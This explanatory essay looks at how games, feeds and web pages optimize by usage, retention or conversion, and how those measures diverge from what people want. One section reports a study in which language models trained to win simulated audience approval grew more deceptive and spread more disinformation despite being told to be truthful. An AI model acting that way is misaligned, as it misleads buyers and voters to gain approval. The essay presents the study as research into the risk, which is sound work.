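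Suppose players on a server find 1,000 spread guns and 50 wall guns in a week, and take 300 of the spread guns and 30 of the wall guns. By count, the spread gun is ten times as popular, but players took 60% of the wall guns they found and only 30% of the spread guns. If the game breeds new weapons based on these counts, players will find even fewer wall guns the next week and so take fewer, which will look like a further drop in demand.

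The developers could correct for this by recording how often each gun's preview appeared on players' screens and dividing its pick-ups by that count. No correction can show how much players would have liked a gun that never appeared. The one drop in ten that Galactic Arms Race generates at random matters because it shows players designs that past usage has not favored.

Even among items that people see, presentation affects what they choose. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) describes two experiments in which Americans picked articles from a ranked list that looked like a social media feed. The first had 166 participants and showed no engagement counts. The second had 204, and the researchers assigned like and share counts to the articles at random. These counts still significantly affected which articles people picked, on every topic. The researchers had exaggerated the differences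 between high and low counts to make them easier to notice, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary feeds.

If Petalz shoppers respond to likes in the same way, the game's sales figures partly reflect early luck, and they don't show whether a flower sold well because it was prettier or because it was lucky.

The problem of exposure remains even when people are asked what they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) surveyed people about their values and reordered their feeds to match. But its software could only rearrange posts that the platform had already selected for the "For You" feed based on predicted engagement. Similarly, a player who ranks the guns in her ship can rank only those the game has shown her.

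### How a dull gun outbreeds a better-liked one

Players also use things because they work. Suppose a "needle" gun fires a fast gray stream, while a "spiral" gun fills the screen with color but takes longer to kill anything. All 32 players on a full server carry both, along with a starter weapon, and all of them like the spiral best. They also want to survive, so each spends 70% of her firing time on the needle and 30% on the spiral. Both guns start with a fitness of 200, which changes by one point per second of firing.

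| Firing time per player | Needle's fitness | Spiral's fitness | Share of children from the needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| 10 minutes | 440 | close to 1 | nearly all |

After ten minutes the game has almost stopped breeding spiral guns, even though every player prefers them. Players can keep the spirals they have, but a newcomer will rarely find one.

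The rule that a gun needs more than half the firing speeds this up, but a gentler rule would lead to much the same result. Suppose each gun had children in proportion to how much players fired it, and the children replaced the whole population each generation. If players fired each needle seven times for every three times they fired each spiral, a population that started with equal numbers of both would have about 69 needles for every spiral after five generations.

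Players want to win, so they want the needle during a fight. That doesn't mean they want to find more needles, because one is enough to win with. Firing shows which of her guns a player wants to use now, but evolution needs a measure of which kind she would like more of. If she could choose her next drop, she might well ask for a spiral that kills faster.

Other parts of her behavior would show this. She never discards the spiral, although it takes up a third of her weapon slots, and she may fire it more in easy fights, where the risk is low. A fitness rule that gave some credit for keeping a gun, or counted shots more heavily when the player was in no danger, would let the spiral reproduce.

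Players can also use a gun often out of habit, without liking it. A player may keep firing whichever gun was selected when she logged in, like Hu and colleagues' viewer who never changes the channel. The developers could measure this by having the game select one of her three guns at random at each login and checking how much her firing follows the selection.

### When more use means less value

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of people who keep doing things they would rather stop. Their first example is a party guest who absentmindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who judged by behavior would refill the bowl, but the guest might want someone to take it away.

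The model divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective one that thinks ahead, and assumes that only the reflective self's preferences are what she really wants. Someone who thinks a thoughtless evening can be a good one may reject this assumption. The model also assumes that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading what users want and not from greed.

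The user goes through items one at a time, such as videos or short missions. Four numbers describe her situation:

- **v** is the average value of an item to her reflective self.
- **W** is the value of whatever else she could do with the time.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

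Her session has two phases. While she still wants more, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, she gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she leaves as soon as an item fails to hook her, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to her, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

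She knows roughly what a visit is worth to her, so she doesn't come if that value is negative. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content increasingly moreish, with v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.8.

| p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A company that tracked only session length would see sessions grow steadily longer until a devoted user suddenly left. The longest possible session here is 15 items, and at that length the user gets no value from her visits.

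Better content also lengthens sessions. If q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while p stays at 0, because the items stay interesting for longer, her sessions double from five items to ten and their value doubles from 10 to 20. If p rises to 0.83 instead, her sessions also double, but their value falls to 5. The company can't use session length to distinguish the two cases.

Sessions can also grow without any impulsive behavior when users take longer to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. A game can lengthen sessions in the same way by doubling the number of shots it takes to destroy a station.

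Some moreishness may be worth having, because exciting things are often good too. Suppose that v rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user then does best when p is about 0.55. Her sessions last about six items and are worth 11.5 to her, compared with 10 when p is 0. But a platform that kept lengthening her sessions would go past that point, until she was consuming nearly 20 items for no benefit.

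### When use is still a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing use comes close to maximizing value when no content is very moreish and all items are worth about the same. People who aren't hooked leave when they have had enough, and if items have similar value, a person who stays longer has found more items she wanted.

They also put a limit on the damage. Let α be the highest value of p for any available content, let β be the most by which the average value of any content differs from a typical value v₀, and let T be the length of the session that would be best for the user. By maximizing use, the platform costs her at most

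2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With v₀ at 3, β at 0.1 and T at 5, that session is worth about 10 to her. She loses at most about 1.2 if α is 0.05 and 4.1 if α is 0.5.

The model describes how long people stay, whereas Galactic Arms Race compares the guns in one player's ship. Her impulse to play another mission adds firing time to whichever guns she uses, but doesn't by itself favor one over another. The game is therefore less prone to this problem than one that credited a gun with the minutes its owner stayed online. The second condition still matters. In the example of the needle and the spiral, a minute of firing the spiral was worth more to the player than a minute of firing the needle, so counting minutes wrongly favored the needle.

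A company can check whether people are enjoying its product or are only hooked on it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing changes in use with satisfaction surveys. They also suggest counting how many people visit at all, because a change that lengthens sessions while driving some users away is a warning sign. Another test is to suggest a break, because people who are enjoying themselves will mostly carry on, while people who are only hooked will tend to leave.

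### What Twitter users said they wanted

The best field test comparing what people use with what they say they want comes from social media. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared the algorithm's choices with what users said they wanted.

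In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

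The table shows the difference the algorithm made compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, as the author's out-group | +0.24 |
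| Reader's feeling about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |

Hostility in the table means hostility from a tweet's author toward the opposing political side, whichever side the reader is on. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the most recent tweets. But when Milli and colleagues asked users, they liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better than the most recent tweets. If ratings followed a bell curve, a user would prefer a random tweet from the algorithm to a random recent one about 52% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when the algorithm's tweet was political. Use was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted overall and a misleading one for political tweets.

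The comparison was demanding because users had already chosen whom to follow. It is limited because the participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and because the researchers looked at a single moment. The algorithm also affects whom users follow, since people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about 20. Its tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

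Whether stated preferences favor one's own group seems to depend on the group. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which found that ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did. The Twitter result may also reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked. When Milli and colleagues ranked the less hostile of equally rated tweets higher, the timeline had much less hostility toward opponents and did not show people more from their own side.

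### Surveys and controls in practice

Platforms can't ask about every item, but they can use a few answers to interpret everyone's behavior, as the researchers did with the Mario clone. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for short videos. It asks randomly chosen viewers one question about how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. A small model learns to predict the answers from the main system's predictions of behavior, then predicts answers for people who were never asked.

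The answers showed that the company had often misjudged viewers' interests by relying on usage. Viewers said that only 48.3% of the videos its older rules had matched to their interests did match them. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are Meta's own figures for a change it decided to keep, but they show that satisfaction and use can rise together, and that understanding people's tastes better can help a company that wants them to stay longer.

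Users can also object to what they see. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers trained TikTok accounts to receive videos on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then signaled that they had lost interest, explicitly in some runs and only through behavior in others. Both methods made the topic appear less over time. In a first experiment with cooking, explicit signals brought the feed back to about the level of an account with no personalization. Behavior alone worked as well in only five of 15 runs. An algorithm can therefore learn dislike from behavior, but explicit signals are more reliable.

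Few people may bother to report what doesn't interest them, however. Only three of Xie and Qi's 12 interviewees marked posts as "not interested", and one complained that the app replaced them with more posts from the same category.

Stated preferences are more informative when people have to make trade-offs. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults saw a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among the posts according to what they wanted more of. The study counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content one coin or none. This threshold may find too many gaps, because a person who liked all eight posts equally would give most of them a single coin. But the limited coins do prevent anyone from rating everything highly, much as the three weapon slots prevent players from keeping every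 weapon.

### How far this applies to games

The political findings don't carry over, because guns have no political content. The gap between use and liking may also be smaller in Galactic Arms Race than on Twitter, because players make more deliberate choices. A player who swaps one gun for another has to compare them, while a user can linger on a tweet without deciding to. In a version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model where users must pick the next item themselves, having to choose interrupts the impulse to continue, although an enticing preview can set it off again. A player might grab a gun on impulse because its preview looks spectacular, but impulse alone is unlikely to make her keep it for a month.

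Players use things in games to win, which people mostly don't do in feeds. Firing a weapon in Galactic Arms Race may therefore be a worse guide to taste than reading a post. Petalz avoids this problem, but exposure and popularity affect what its players choose, as they do in any feed.

There is little evidence from interactive settings. Besides the Mario clone, the nearest case is the virtual museum, for which Damouni and colleagues defined engagement narrowly, as attention steady enough for reading. Their software was therefore not designed to detect enjoyment.

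A small studio could test how well firing reflects preference by showing each player the gun she fires most and another she has kept for at least a week, then asking which kind she would like to find more of. With 200 answers, the result would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. If 80% chose the gun they fired most, the developers could keep breeding new guns from the most-fired ones with some confidence. If only half did, firing would be no better than chance at predicting which of the two guns a player preferred.

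## When the loop is run for retention or revenue

Hastings and colleagues wanted people to play for longer. They wrote at the start of their journal paper that if a game could keep renewing its content, "players would remain engaged longer". But they expected longer play to follow from better guns. A studio that wanted to turn their game into a means of keeping people playing could leave most of the code unchanged.

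Running the loop for retention or revenue would first change what the server records. The server would credit a gun with what a player does after firing it, such as logging in the next day or buying something, instead of the time she spends firing it.

The studio would also need to profit from that behavior. The 2009 game was free, and the commercial version was a one-time purchase, so an extra hour of play earned the developers nothing directly. A studio that gives its game away and sells ship decorations in it can earn money each time a player comes back.

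These two changes bring a third, which matters most to players. A player's firing time adds up to 100% across her guns, so the developers cannot increase the total and can only learn how she divides it. They can, however, increase her chance of returning tomorrow. A better gun raises it, but so does a reward that expires at midnight, a run of easy wins, or a collection with one item missing, like the species chart that the Petalz developers added to keep people playing. A studio that judges itself by how many players return can either make better guns or work on players' habits, and working on habits often costs less.

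### Two ways to score a gun

Let tᵢ be the time a player spends firing gun i. The two kinds of fitness are

usage: Uᵢ = tᵢ / (her total firing time)

retention: Rᵢ = the probability that she returns tomorrow if the game gives her gun i

The formula for U is a simplified version of the Galactic Arms Race rule, without the floor, the ceiling and the decay. To base fitness on revenue, the studio would replace the player's probability of returning with her expected spending.

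A hypothetical game has two guns. The comet fires a steady, bright stream. The flicker misfires four times out of five but clears the screen when it does fire, and players can buy parts that make it misfire less. The developers randomly give each new player a comet, a flicker or both, and fill the remaining slots with starter weapons.

| Measure | Comet | Flicker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firing time among players given both | 70% | 20% |
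| Players given only this gun who return the next day | 40% | 46% |
| Average spending in the first week | $0.10 | $0.25 |

Given a choice, players use the comet over the flicker by 3.5 to 1. Retention favors the flicker by only 1.15 to 1, but that advantage compounds. If each generation of guns replaces the last and the two start in equal numbers, selection by retention leaves about four flickers for every comet after ten generations and 16 after twenty. Selection by spending favors the flicker by 2.5 to 1 and leaves about 98 for every comet after only five generations, so the game almost stops making the gun that players use most.

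Players who own the flicker may be having a good time, since a gun that might do something spectacular is exciting. They may also be coming back because they feel close to fixing it, and the return rate is the same in either case.

Retention has one advantage over usage. A player with three bad guns still divides 100% of her firing among them, so one can reach a high fitness just by being the least bad. If she quits the game, the retention scores of all three fall.

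Retention is also much harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 46% retention, the developers would need about 1,060 players for each gun. The Galactic Arms Race server created hundreds of guns for every account, so nobody could have measured how any one gun affected retention. A studio would have to train a model on many players' records and use it to predict a new gun's effect. It would also have to hand out some guns at random, because a gun that only veterans find will seem to bring people back even if they would have come back anyway. Selection by retention is therefore mostly an option for companies with very large audiences.

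### Difficulty and opponents chosen to keep people playing

Electronic Arts, a large game publisher, has such an audience, and in 2017 its researchers published two papers on using it. One concerns games that adjust their difficulty to the player. Most such games follow rules of thumb, such as making a level easier when the player seems frustrated. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) argue that nobody can work out how strong the adjustment should be without a numerical goal. Their goal was to maximize engagement across the whole game. Their model treats a player's progress as a network of levels and attempts, with a chance of winning, losing or quitting at each point, and sets the difficulty to keep the player in the network as long as possible. They reported up to 9% more engagement in Electronic Arts games, with no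 effect on revenue.

A small example shows what this goal can recommend. Suppose a player quits for good after 5% of her wins and 10% of her losses, and let w be her chance of winning each attempt. If there is always another level, the average number of attempts before she quits is

1 / (0.05w + 0.10(1 − w))

If she is on the game's last level, winning also ends her play, and the average becomes

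1 / (1 − 0.90(1 − w))

| Chance of winning each attempt | Attempts if levels never run out | Attempts on the last level |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 5.3 |

The player reacts to winning and losing the same way in both columns, but a studio gets the most attempts by letting her win when it has more levels to show her and stopping her from winning when it has none. Real players lose patience as their losses pile up, so no sensible studio would make winning impossible. Still, the example suggests an advantage of endless evolved content, because a studio that can always make another level or gun has less reason to stall players.

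The other paper, *EOMM* (2017), is about choosing opponents. Online games usually pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy fair matches most. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues argue that fair matches aren't always best for engagement. Their system, engagement optimized matchmaking, estimates how likely each player is to stop playing after each possible result, then pairs waiting players so that as few as possible stop. They prove that pairing by equal skill is a special case of this method, and is the right choice only under a simplified assumption that rarely holds. Fair matches would be best if, for example, everyone were least likely to quit after a close game, whatever had happened before.

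Suppose two strong players and two weak ones are waiting for a match, and one of the strong players has just lost three in a row. She has a 20% chance of quitting if she loses again. Each of the others has a 6% chance of quitting after a loss, and everyone has a 4% chance after a win. In a fair match, each side wins half the time. When a strong player meets a weak one, the strong player wins 90% of the time.

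| | Chance of quitting, fair pairs | Chance of quitting, strong against weak |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player on a losing streak | 12% | 5.6% |
| Other strong player | 5% | 4.2% |
| Each weak player | 5% | 5.8% |
| Expected quitters among the four | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The unfair pairing keeps about six players from quitting in every hundred such groups. The weak players lose nine matches out of ten under it, but this barely affects the result, because the calculation counts only people who quit and the weak players rarely do.

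Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation built on data from a popular Electronic Arts game and found a significant improvement in engagement. That result depends on the quitting rates used in the simulation, and players might behave differently if the new system arranged every match. The simulation also doesn't show that any Electronic Arts game uses the method.

Whether a system serves or manages the player depends partly on whether it would still work if she understood it. A Galactic Arms Race player who learns that firing a gun makes the game evolve more like it can steer the evolution of weapons better. If the player on the losing streak learned that the game had matched her with someone she was likely to beat, the win would probably mean less to her. A studio could settle the matter by openly offering both kinds of match and letting players choose.

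### Web pages that evolve toward sales

Risto Miikkulainen, who developed NEAT with Stanley, later helped apply evolution to web pages at Sentient Technologies. A shop or subscription service wants visitors to "convert", for example by registering or buying, and the conversion rate is the share of visitors who do.

Designers usually improve a page by A/B testing, in which some visitors see the old version, others see a version with one change, and the company keeps whichever converts more visitors. A page with eight elements, each in four versions, has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible designs, but changing one element at a time would test only 24 alternatives to the original. It would miss a red button that works only with a particular new headline.

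*Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes Ascend, a system that searches these combinations by evolution. Ascend shows many designs to real visitors at the same time, and the designs that convert more people become parents of new ones. Miikkulainen and colleagues report improvements of over 43% beyond human designs. A relative gain of that size would turn 500 registrations per 10,000 visitors into about 715. This is stronger evidence that the method works than anything from the Galactic Arms Race server, because the old page serves as a control and the outcome is the one the company cares about.

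Two follow-up papers deal with problems that any loop of this kind has. One problem is that a design can do well by luck. Suppose the old page converts 5% of visitors, and a new design converts three of its first 20, or 15%. A design no better than the old page would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so in a test of 50 such designs, about four would. *A Comparison of the Taguchi Method and Evolutionary Optimization in Multivariate Testing* (2018) therefore ranks designs by the probability that they beat the old page rather than by their measured rate. The calculation starts from the average of all the designs tested, which brings the estimate for a design with a lucky start closer to that average.

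The other problem is that every visitor who sees a poor design during testing may be a lost sale. *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2018) uses a bandit algorithm, which adjusts how many visitors each design gets as results come in. Suppose one of ten designs converts 8% of visitors and the others convert 4%. Splitting 10,000 visitors equally gives 440 conversions. Showing each design to 200 people and then sending everyone else to the best one gives about 728, if the software identifies it correctly. The method has one mode for finding the best design reliably and another for keeping conversions high throughout the test. The same trade-off applies in Galactic Arms Race, which reserves a fifth of its drops for guns that players haven't chosen.

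Miikkulainen and colleagues call their approach "massively parallel interactive evolution". As interactive evolution requires, visitors' actions replace a computed measure of quality. But while players who breed a flower are choosing that flower, visitors who register are choosing a subscription, and their registration is counted as a choice of the page. If a page that states the price converts 5% of visitors and 90% of them are later glad they signed up, it produces 4.5 satisfied customers per hundred visitors. If a page that mentions the price only in small print converts 8% and 40% are glad, it produces 3.2. Selection by conversion would still breed from the second page. The company could avoid this by counting only customers who stay for three months, but it would then have to wait three months for its fitness values.

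### Training on an audience's approval

Because a language model can write anything, selecting among its outputs can favor claims that nobody planned, whereas a page with fixed elements can mislead people only in ways its designers put there. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this in three simulated settings: selling products, running for election and posting on social media. They optimized competing models to win more approval from a simulated audience, then measured how much the models' misbehavior had changed.

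| Setting | Gain in success | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

If false posts win slightly more often than true ones, training on the winners makes false posts more common, just as breeding makes the flicker gun more common when it has a small advantage. This can happen even though nobody rewarded the models for lying and El and Zou told them to be truthful.

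The social media figure is a relative increase, so its importance depends on the starting rate. If two posts in a hundred had contained disinformation before training, nearly six would have afterwards. That is a large change for 7.5% more engagement, but most posts would still be true. The simulated audience is a bigger limitation because, unlike simulated readers, real ones sometimes look things up, talk to friends or remember that a seller cheated them last month. The experiment shows that competition for approval can make models less honest, but it doesn't measure how much less honest they would become in front of actual voters or customers.

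This danger depends heavily on what the content can express. In Galactic Arms Race, selection by retention could at worst produce an irritating gun, because the guns contain no claims that could mislead a player.

### Feeds of generated videos and games

Companies have already built social media feeds in which AI generates everything people watch. OpenAI released its Sora app on September 30, 2025, together with the video model Sora 2. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), the company was trying to capture the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos attract on TikTok and Instagram. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* cites estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures that downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million by February. People spent about $2.1 million in the app over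 its lifetime, mostly to generate more videos than they could for free. That is less than 64 cents per download, even counting only November's downloads.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026 without giving a reason, and the app stopped working on April 26. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and had once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, gives this as the reason for the closure, but the article's summary attributes the closure to the cost of the computing power Sora used. Cost is the more plausible reason, since Sora earned so little.

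Meta's equivalent, Vibes, has lasted longer. It started in September 2025 as a feed inside the Meta AI app, and in February 2026 Meta was testing it as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Meta cited "strong early traction" and reported that the amount of content people generated in its AI app had tripled in a year. Social Media Today points out that people had no easy way to make such videos there a year earlier, so the comparison favors Vibes. Kumari (2026), in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*, notes that Meta gave no usage figures and planned to test subscriptions, with a limited number of free videos each month.

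Users of Vibes can also remix a video they find in the feed, according to Kumari. This works much like branching on Picbreeder. People choose the parents and write the changes, so human taste still shapes every generation. But they can remix only what the feed shows them. If the feed ranks videos by how long people watch, watch time determines which videos can become parents.

In July 2026 Meta brought the idea to games with Pocket, an app where people make small games by describing them to an AI and browse other people's games in a social feed (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). If almost anyone can make a game in minutes, there are far more candidates, and the choice of which ones to show matters more.

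Some game platforms apply selection by playtime to the people who make the games. No algorithm has to breed the games, because creators copy what earns money. In 2020 Roblox, a platform for user-made games, introduced payments that depended on how long its paying subscribers spent in each game. Since 2023, Epic Games has paid makers of games inside Fortnite from a pool of revenue divided according to engagement. These payments let creators earn money without pushing players to buy things, which is clearly better for a child who only wants to play. But under a pure payment per minute, a game that players leave running for three hours earns 18 times as much as a wonderful one that takes ten minutes. Creators who notice this will make longer games, and those who don't may run out of money.

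### Can't players simply leave?

A studio could reply that this concern about the measure is excessive. People don't keep returning to games they dislike, so maximizing return visits requires making a game people enjoy, and anyone who doesn't enjoy it can uninstall it. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* summarizes an Electronic Arts patent on adjusting difficulty that rests on this reasoning. People enjoy games less, and so play them less, when they are too easy or too hard, so a game can keep people playing longer by choosing a suitable difficulty for each player.

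The first half of the reply is often true, since players tend to leave a broken game and stay with a good one. But the experiments on other games suggest that session length is an unreliable guide to how good a game is. The strong players of *Colwell's Castle Defence* spent less time on the version they enjoyed more, and the longest sessions of *Darwin's Demons* were against aliens that had stopped fighting back.

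Returning the next day is better evidence of enjoyment than staying another ten minutes, because a player has to decide to log in again but may start one more mission at midnight without really deciding to. But a studio can give her reasons to return that have nothing to do with enjoyment. A Petalz seller whose listing expires after six days has to come back to renew it, and a player who has spent 300 hours on a collection stays partly because she would lose it by quitting.

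Being able to leave also protects players only from the worst outcomes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can remove nearly all the value of a visit before the user leaves. In the matchmaking example, the weak players lose nine out of ten matches, and almost all of these players stay.

A studio may notice too late that players are leaving. Suppose that each day until she quits, a player has a 40% chance of logging in and a 1% chance of quitting for good. On average, she will log in on about 40 days in total. The studio introduces daily rewards, which raise her chance of logging in to 46% but wear her out, so her chance of quitting rises to 1.5%. She now logs in on about 31 days. But in a two-week test, she logs in 5.8 times with the rewards and 5.3 times without them. The studio sees an 11% improvement and keeps a feature that reduces her total logins by nearly a quarter.

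A longer test would catch this mistake, and the studio would have good reason to run one. Players are more likely to enjoy the games they keep playing for a year or two, so retention is a much better measure over that period than over a fortnight. But a studio that tunes its game every week cannot wait a year for each result.

The studio can't rely on long tests alone, though, because a habit can also last for a year. It would need satisfaction surveys too, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. If the features that raise returns also raise satisfaction, the reply holds for that game.

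### Maven, a network without likes

Kenneth Stanley, who worked on both Galactic Arms Race and Petalz, has tried to build a large online service that avoids this kind of optimization. He and Joel Lehman, another of Petalz's developers, argued in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that setting an ambitious objective can prevent people from reaching it. Part of the inspiration was Picbreeder, where Stanley had watched a picture that looked like alien eyes evolve into one that looked like a car. Someone searching for a car would have discarded the earlier picture. After leading a team at OpenAI that worked on open-ended algorithms, Stanley co-founded Maven, a social network that opened to the public in May 2024.

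Likes and follower counts work as fitness values on an ordinary social network. A post that gets many likes reaches more people, who can like it too, and users learn to write more posts of that kind. The social network Maven had no likes or follower counts, and its users followed interests instead of people. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Kenneth Stanley created a new social network based on serendipity and divergence* describes it as a social network without the popularity contest. ETCentric's *New Social Network Maven Favors Serendipity Over Followers* says that the founders drew on the principles of open-ended systems and wanted to make fortunate discoveries more likely.

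An AI system read each post, identified the interests it touched on, and showed it to people who followed any of them. A post about the acoustics of old churches might reach people interested in music, architecture or religion. The feed listed all the interests in a post, so someone who came for the music could start following architecture. According to ZDNET's *Anxiety-free social media?*, users could also mute topics and choose whether to see only their own interests or also others the AI predicted they might like.

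Choosing an interest and muting a topic are explicit ratings, so Maven relied much more on what people said they wanted than on what held their attention. Its chief technology officer, Jimmy Secretan, who had also worked on Picbreeder, told *Wired* that the company had not seen widespread abuse and that a one-line put-down "just doesn't get you much on this site". That fits the theory, but Maven was also small, and people often behave better on small sites.

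Without likes, it is harder to tell a good post from a dull one on the same subject. If a user follows gardening and 50 people post about it in a day, the user's interests alone give no reason to rank one post above another. Maven was also short of posts. *Maven Imported 1.12 Million Fediverse Posts* reports that the company copied that many posts from Mastodon and connected networks without the posters' consent, and had an AI tag them. The report puts Maven's funding at about $2 million, some of it from Ev Williams, a co-founder of Twitter. Altman was another investor.

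ZDNET noted soon after the launch that Maven seemed to have few users and would need more money within months. In August 2024, three months after the launch, Stanley stepped down as chief executive, saying that the company had not grown as much as investors wanted before putting in more money. He later joined Lila Sciences, another AI company, to work on open-endedness.

Maven did not select posts by how much attention they got, but its investors still decided whether to keep funding it by how fast it grew. Galactic Arms Race never had this problem, because a university research project can run a server for a thousand players without needing a million. Maven's failure to grow doesn't show that people prefer likes and follower counts. Most new social networks fail whatever their design, because people go where their friends already are, and three months is a short trial.
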